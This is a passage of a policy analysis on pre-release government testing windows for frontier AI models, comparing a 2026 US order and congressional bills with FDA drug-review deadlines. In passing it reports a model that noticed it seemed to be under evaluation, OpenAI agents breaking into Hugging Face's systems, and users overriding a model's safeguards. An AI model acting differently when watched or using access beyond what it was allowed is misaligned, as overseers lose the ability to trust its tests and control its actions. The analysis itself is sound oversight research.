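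The framework may well fill the gaps in the order, for example by stating when the 30 days begin or what happens to unfinished tests, but outsiders can't check. They also can't tell which developers have used the window, how many days the government had with each model, or whether any developer delayed a release because of what the testers found. A company that the White House did not invite in August may not know how to find out whether its next model is covered.

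### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The best-documented case began before the framework existed. In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

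OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June with about 20 companies. Accounts of the government's role differ. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". But Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Approving each customer amounts to a veto, which the government would not have if OpenAI only shared the names with it. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also describes the companies as approved by the government.

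According to the same Axios report, OpenAI said the government supported a wider launch unless concerns came up in an "additional testing period". Broad access followed on 9 July, according to the technology website Automated Home. If that date is right, the limited stage lasted 13 days.

Those 13 days fell outside the order's 30-day window because they came after OpenAI had released the models to trusted partners, which is when the window ends. The government had seen the models' capabilities before 26 June, but OpenAI did not say when, so the total length of the government's review is unknown. The case shows that the stage between partner release and public release, on which the order sets no time limit, can matter as much as the window.

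By then, OpenAI had itself spent several weeks attacking its safeguards and used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours on automated attempts to break them. Ten thousand A100 chips could do that in about three days. Human experts had also tried to misuse the models, and OpenAI planned for them to continue during the preview. It reported that Sol, the strongest of the three models, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own under the conditions tested. It also said that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for the phased release.

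OpenAI also objected to the arrangement, saying it did not want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. Delayed drug approvals do similar harm by keeping treatments from patients, but a developer that loses sales during a delay has an obvious interest in stressing that harm.

The public record does not show what the government's testers did in those 13 days or whether they found anything. Outsiders therefore cannot distinguish a careful review that found no serious problem from a brief formality.

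OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but it had just seen the government act against a company that lacked its approval. Earlier in June, the government had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing security concerns. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disputed the order but had to take the models offline. Order 14409 creates no power to block a model, but the government already had other powers that could have much the same effect, with no 30-day limit. Developers may therefore treat a voluntary window as less optional than its wording suggests.

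### Proposals in Congress

Several proposals from autumn 2026 would replace or supplement the voluntary window. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, is the most similar to a drug review. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes its main terms. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* covers a plan that Senator Maria Cantwell published on 7 October, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) covers a draft that Anthropic shared privately with members of Congress. The table compares the three proposals with the June order.

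| Proposal | Who reviews | Time allowed | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Government, led by the NSA; voluntary | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None |
| American AI Security Act | NSA; mandatory | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but may go ahead if the government runs out of time |
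| Cantwell framework | Government and independent experts | Continuous testing, with audits before release | Auditors verify that developers meet federal safeguards before release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Regular reviews; 72 hours to report an imminent risk | Commerce can ask a federal judge to halt a model |

The American AI Security Act would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks. It would also require a new review when a developer substantially modifies a model. Developers often update their models after release, so this could multiply the number of reviews, depending on how regulators define "substantially".

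Under this bill, the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The NSA team would then lose any say over the release, whereas an FDA team can still refuse approval after missing its deadline. NSA reviewers would therefore face far more pressure in the last days of a review.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Anthropic's draft relies on such organizations instead. Under the draft, Commerce could go to court only over a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading labs has done harm on that scale.

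In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In the House, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Washington Examiner). Lori Trahan, one of the act's two sponsors, was rewriting it in November to expand safety incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

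Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules on frontier models but predicts that divided government will make the timing and scope of any law uncertain.

### How long outside evaluators have had

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, gives 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of adequate time for evaluating most of the serious risks it covers. This is meant to be enough time for evaluators to design their tests, fix errors in them, run them and analyse the results. The 30 calendar days in the US order are about the same length, but they are a maximum, and a review could be much shorter.

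Outside evaluators have often had less than the 20 business days in the EU's example. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had about three weeks (15 business days) with OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025. METR described its testing as relatively short and expected that more work to draw out the model's abilities would reveal higher performance.

Earlier the same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests, and was confident in its methods.

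The GPT-4 tester's account comes closest in this record to showing that testers would have missed something in a short window. But it is one person's recollection, and testers in 2022 were still working out their methods. A team with ready-made tests might have found the same capabilities in the first week. OpenAI's reply is plausible for tests that a computer can run and score, but automation helps less when evaluators don't yet know which test they need.

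Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Apollo Research, a company that tests whether AI models deceive their users or developers, had received an early version 12 days before, on 24 January. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be under evaluation, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Apollo judged that learning more would require substantial new experiments that would take a long time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card, its published account of the model's testing and safety.

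Like the FDA when it issues a complete response, Apollo declined to give a verdict it could not support. But a complete response keeps a drug off the market, while Anthropic could release Opus 4.6 without Apollo's assessment. An evaluator under this kind of deadline has less reason to lower its standard than an FDA team does, because it can report that it did not finish. But the public then gets the model with less information about it.

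Testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human input, is likely to take longer than testing chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, points out that checking whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Evaluators have to examine every step, and they still have no standard process for doing so.

Evaluators may also complain less than they would like. Developers can limit their access or stop working with them, as the Associated Press notes, so an evaluator that criticizes a short deadline may risk losing its next contract. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI evaluators anonymously, as the inspectors did with FDA reviewers.

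### No dataset on review time and incidents

There appears to be no published dataset that links the length of a review, or how close it came to its deadline, to later incidents involving the same AI model. The few durations given above measure different intervals. METR's three weeks and Apollo's 12 days run from first access to public release, while the 13 days for GPT-5.6 run from partner release to public release.

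A useful dataset would need the dates when each evaluator got access and finished, as well as both release dates. It would also need a consistent record of later incidents and some measure of how widely people used each model, just as drug studies need prescription data. The US government holds some of the dates, but it has kept its framework private, and CAISI has stopped publishing its findings. In August, members of Congress began asking why.

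Even with complete records, researchers could learn little for some years about whether short reviews lead to more serious incidents, because there are so few frontier models. Suppose the risk of a serious incident were 20% after a short review and 10% after a long one. A study of 20 models with short reviews and 20 with long ones would detect that difference only about one time in seven. Developers also change their models and safeguards after release, so researchers would have to decide whether an incident six months later involved the model that the evaluators had tested.

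## Which findings carry over to AI review windows

Some proposals to regulate AI are already modeled on the FDA. *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines an agency that would approve frontier models. It suggests funding the agency partly through fees on developers, as the user-fee law does for drugs, and warns that the fees could lead to regulatory capture. The deadline studies are harder to apply because there appear to be no measurements of whether AI reviews get worse as a deadline approaches. Most conclusions about AI therefore have to be inferred from how AI and drug reviews differ.

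### The conditions behind the drug findings

A deadline can lower the standard of drug approvals only if several conditions hold at the same time. The table compares these conditions with the June 2026 order and the American AI Security Act, the bill that would make NSA reviews mandatory.

| Condition | FDA drug review | June 2026 order | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision is due | Yes, approval or a complete response | No, the government's access simply ends | Yes, recommendations to the developer |
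| Lateness has a penalty | Yes, to reputation and possibly to fees | No formal penalty | Yes, the developer may release the model |
| The reviewer can refuse or ask for more | Yes | No | Partly, through recommendations and up to 30 more days |
| Many cases compete for staff | Yes | Probably | Probably more, as modified models need new reviews |
| Harm shows up in later records | Yes, imperfectly | Rarely | Rarely |

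The most important difference is that testers under the order have no approval decision to make. The worry about drug deadlines is that an FDA team will approve a drug it should have studied for longer. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that developers need not hold a model back if federal evaluators have not finished. The more likely failure is therefore that testers run out of time and the developer releases the model anyway.

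Two decisions could still be rushed, one before the review window and one after it. First, the government decides whether a model is covered, and if a developer asks shortly before its planned release, a hasty "no" means the model gets no review. After the window, the developer decides whether to launch. Its launch date works much like a goal date, because staff and investors notice a delay at once, while the harm from launching too early is uncertain and comes later. The drug studies may be a better guide to developers' own safety teams than to the government's testers.

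The government may also be approving models in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report from 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. If officials start giving this signal for every model, they will have to decide by each launch date, and the drug findings will apply more directly.

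The order sets no penalty for unfinished tests, but developers can still put pressure on the testers. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying an Axios report about the secret framework, claims that the framework limits company employees' use of a new model during the 30-day review. If so, the developer loses research time as well as sales with each day of review. Participation is voluntary, so a developer whose review overran might not take part again.

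The much harsher penalty in the American AI Security Act won't necessarily make the NSA's reviews lenient, because in Cohen and colleagues' model, pressure also leads to more hasty refusals. An NSA team with doubts on day 29 could issue sweeping recommendations just to keep some control over the release.

An FDA team with doubts can send a complete response letter, but the order gives AI testers no comparable option. The government has instead used informal requests, as with GPT-5.6, and export controls. According to Mondaq's *License To Model*, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive on Fable 5. An official with moderate doubts about a model would probably find a shutdown too drastic, and an informal request has no defined grounds or time limit.

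Caseload matters because drug reviewers work on many applications at once. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Cohen and colleagues describe the December surge in approvals as regulators finishing pending work before the next period.

There are far fewer frontier models than drugs, but their reviews could still overlap. If ten covered models a year each got a 30-day review, and launch dates fell at random, about 80% of the reviews would overlap with at least one other. The real number of covered models is unknown, though *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) suggests that the agency wants a large caseload.

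More money for testers would help. El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, an Associated Press report in Spanish, notes that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the Commerce Department's small testing centre more funding and support. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that this centre, rather than the NSA, should lead the evaluations. Developer fees could also fund testing. But if Congress tied renewal of the fees to meeting deadlines, as it did for drugs, AI testers would face a penalty for lateness that they don't yet face.

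The last condition, that harm shows up in later records, holds least well for AI. A hacker who uses a model to break into a hospital's network has no reason to reveal which model, so testers may never learn that they missed something. But some AI failures surface much sooner than drug harms. The directive on Fable 5 came within days of the model's public release and cited reports that users could override its safeguards.

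### How much a window can find

An invented example shows how much a short window might miss. Suppose serious problems take testers 20 days to find on average, and each problem still undiscovered has the same chance of being found every day. The share found after t days is then

1 − e^(−t/20)

The table applies this to the 14 days that, according to BGR, some industry officials wanted, the 30 days in the order, and the 90 days in the May draft.

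| Assumption | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, 20 days on average | 50% | 78% | 99% |
| Testers work twice as fast | 75% | 95% | over 99% |
| The first week goes on setting up | 30% | 68% | 98% |
| A third of problems appear only in use | 34% | 52% | 66% |

Doubling the rate of work in a 14-day window achieves almost as much as extending the window to 30 days. In practice, extra staff can replace time only if the work divides easily, and some tests have to wait for the results of others.

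Setup time limits testing most when the review window is short. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests, and often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. If setup took a week, as in the table's third row, they would have had almost no time left for testing.

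The average time to find a problem also doesn't show which problems remain. Suppose half the problems take 5 days to find on average and the other half take 35, so the overall average is still 20. After 14 days, testers would have found 94% of the easy problems but only 33% of the hard ones. The combined figure, 63%, is higher than the 50% in the table, but almost all the remaining problems are hard to find, and skilled attackers can spend much longer than 14 days looking for them.

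The figures for 90 days assume that a full team works on one model throughout. A single team that reviews ten models a year has an average of 36.5 days for each, so it could find at most about 84% of the problems. A longer official window would not raise that limit without more staff.

Testers might also find less in the final days. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that a hard deadline may discourage testers from pursuing an unexpected finding if doing so would delay their planned tests. This is the closest AI equivalent to the problem with near-deadline drug approvals, but nobody has measured the effect.

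Unfinished testing is most harmful when people mistake it for a clean result. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government could encourage participation by letting companies say their models had successfully completed the 30-day security review. Customers would probably take that to mean the model had passed, when it might mean only that 30 days had gone by.

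### What happens when time runs out

A developer that had to wait until testing was finished could not plan a launch, and officials could delay its model indefinitely by adding tests. But if release is automatic when the review window ends, testers lose their influence just when they know most about the model.

De Mooy proposes a maximum period followed by release, unless the government invokes a defined legal authority and gives its reasons. Each review would end in one of five outcomes, with a written explanation:

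- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a bounded delay to gather more evidence
- restriction under a named legal authority

The bounded delay would be especially useful because it gives a team with doubts an alternative to clearing the model. A quick second review does the same for the regulator in the earlier example. The delay would need a fixed length and a specific question to answer, or officials could impose it on every model that made them uneasy.

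The American AI Security Act could also reduce the pressure on the NSA by allowing release on the deadline but requiring the developer to act on recommendations that came later. The testers would have less reason to rush, because they would no longer lose all their influence if they missed the deadline. Some harm might occur before the recommendations arrived, so this approach would suit models that the developer can still change or withdraw after release.

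### Extensions and changed models

An AI review window needs a rule like the FDA's extension for major amendments, because developers often keep working on a model while others test it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn that even within 20 business days, the tested version may come to differ too much from the released one.

If a late change doesn't extend the review, the final version may be released almost untested. But if every change restarts the review, developers have a reason not to fix the problems that testers find. A reasonable compromise would be to add a few days and repeat only the tests whose results the change might affect.

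Extensions for unexpected findings have at least one precedent. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that they planned to spend two days there but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits to clarify questions and address limitations in their draft report. No launch depended on this investigation, so OpenAI had less to lose by agreeing. A developer days from releasing a model might refuse, so the right to an extension shouldn't depend on the developer's consent.

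In the invented example, extending a review from 30 days to 60 raises the share of problems found from 78% to 95%. Extending only the reviews where testers are still pursuing a serious lead could achieve part of that gain without delaying every model.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues prefer that evaluators work inside companies continuously. Where that isn't feasible, they suggest reviews that end when the evaluators meet agreed criteria, perhaps with a maximum length. They focus mainly on risks from developers' internal use of AI, where a longer review need not delay a launch. Using such criteria to end a pre-release review would cost the developer more and lead to more arguments about whether the testing was finished.

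### Crowded periods and second reviews

Cohen and colleagues' proposal to cap monthly approvals would be awkward to apply to AI. Making one developer wait because a rival had applied first would give the rival weeks of extra sales, and whoever controlled the queue could play favourites. Asking developers for their planned dates two or three months ahead would be simpler, so testers could arrange extra staff for busy periods.

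Their other proposal, a second review after a rushed period, suits AI better, because testers can do it after the model's release. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards for all users at once or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

This is not possible once a developer has published a model's weights (the numerical values that make it work), because anyone can keep a copy. Testing before release therefore matters most for open models, but The Blaze's account suggests that the secret framework exempts them.

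Models whose tests were unfinished or overlapped with other reviews most need a second review. A model should also get one when the risk has changed. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest triggers such as a major increase in capability, access to new tools, or a serious incident.

### Staged release

No amount of testing before release will find problems that appear only in use. Releasing a model to a small group first can expose some of them while fewer people are at risk.

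Suppose a third of problems appear only in use, as in the last row of the table. After a 30-day review, trusted partners use the model for 20 days while the testers continue. If the partners find problems at the same rate as the testers, the two groups will have found about 82% of all problems by day 50. Testing for 50 days without users would find only 61%.

Real partners would probably find less than this. They are chosen because they can be trusted, so they are unlikely to misuse the model as a criminal would, and they may not report every problem they notice. De Mooy reports roughly 100 approved organizations and notes that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. A more varied group would find more problems, but each added user increases the possible harm if the model turns out to be dangerous.

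### Publishing what testers did not finish

Unfinished testing would be less misleading if the public knew about it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish the scope of their work along with its main limitations and uncertainties. Developers could remove sensitive information, but the evaluators would say whether the removed material affected their conclusions.

The government could similarly publish how many days it had the model, which broad areas it tested, and what share of the planned tests it completed, without revealing its classified benchmark. More detail could help attackers find weaknesses that nobody had checked for.

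Publishing completion rates would also give testers an incentive to plan fewer or easier tests, just as a rushed drug reviewer might meet the goal date by doing less. Testers would therefore have to settle the plan before receiving the model and record any later changes.

### Arguments for a fixed end date

An open-ended review would give testers enough time but also let officials hold a model back for almost any reason. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order has created an involuntary licensing system in which nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to release a powerful model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action against Fable 5 arbitrary and suggests that the administration's feud with Anthropic was a motive.

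Such suspicions are hard to test when the government does not publish its standards. But whatever the motive was in that case, the government has an opportunity for abuse. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, who warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical president who gives one party's national committee early access before an election but not the other's.

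Transformer's writer accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and the Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. A fixed end date for testing would support these safeguards but can't replace them. The restrictions on Anthropic's models, which De Mooy says lasted nineteen days, came through export controls, so a time limit on testing would not have prevented them.

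Long reviews also delay people who would use a model to protect their own systems. Holding a model back mainly harms defenders if attackers can get a similar one elsewhere, but if the new model is far ahead, a month in which only selected defenders can use it may be very valuable. The Blaze's article also argues that pauses give China time to catch up. This drawback applies to any delay, and it would be much larger for repeated or indefinite holds than for a single 30-day review.

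A third objection is that open-ended reviews favour large firms. A company with several successful products can wait for a decision, but a start-up with one model may run out of money first. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed its framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organizations have asked the White House to publish the framework. A fixed window would not resolve their complaint about secrecy unless small developers could also read the rules.

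The US review might also keep other testers from getting access to models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays reports that the UK's AI Security Institute will not get access to the two companies' new models. It is unclear whether the US framework is the cause. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it was still unresolved in October whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In the invented example, losing one of two equally good teams would cut the share of problems found in 14 days from 75% to 50%. That loss could outweigh the benefit of a somewhat longer US window.

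These arguments favour a fixed end date with narrow grounds for extension over a review with no limit. They do not show that 30 days is the right length, which depends on how quickly testers find problems and how much harm each day of delay does.

### Records to keep now

Outsiders can't currently learn how quickly testers find problems. De Mooy calls for annual public figures on the number of models reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Besides the access and release dates, incident records and usage figures discussed earlier, a study of deadlines would need the following for each model:

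- the date when the developer asked whether the model was covered, and the release dates it originally planned
- the versions that the government tested and the developer released
- the tests planned at the start, and when the testers finished or abandoned each one
- the date of every serious finding
- the staff hours spent each week, and any other reviews under way at the time
- requests for extensions, with the reasons and answers
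- any changes to the model after release

The dates on which testers find problems would be useful soonest, because using them doesn't require waiting for harm after release. If testers find problems at the constant rate in the invented example, the number of new findings should halve about every 14 days. If new problems are still appearing as fast in the fourth week as in the first, 30 days is probably too short. Even a few reviews could give an early indication of this.

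Having two teams test the same model separately would help to estimate how many problems both had missed. Suppose one team finds ten problems and the other finds eight, with five in common. The second team has found half of the first team's problems. If it has also found about half of all the problems, there are about 16 in total. The teams have found 13 between them, so about three remain. The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to find the same easy problems.

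Comparing long and short reviews would be less reliable, because developers choose how much time to give. A cautious developer might allow the full 30 days and also build better safeguards, which would make long reviews look more effective than they are. The government could avoid this bias by randomly choosing which models its testers re-examine after release. The second round would show what the first missed in a fair sample of models, without delaying any launch.

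When a serious problem is found after release, investigators should check whether testers had planned a test for it. If the testers planned the test but never ran it, lack of time is a likely cause. If they ran it and it missed the problem, a longer review window might not have helped. The investigators should make this judgement without knowing how long the review lasted.

The weekly staff hours would help separate the effect of a short window from the effect of an approaching deadline. A short window prevents discoveries that testers would have made later. Deadline pressure would show up as an unusually sharp fall in new findings per hour in the last week, and as leads that testers noticed but did not follow. Testers would have to record those leads at the time, because they could not reliably reconstruct them years later.
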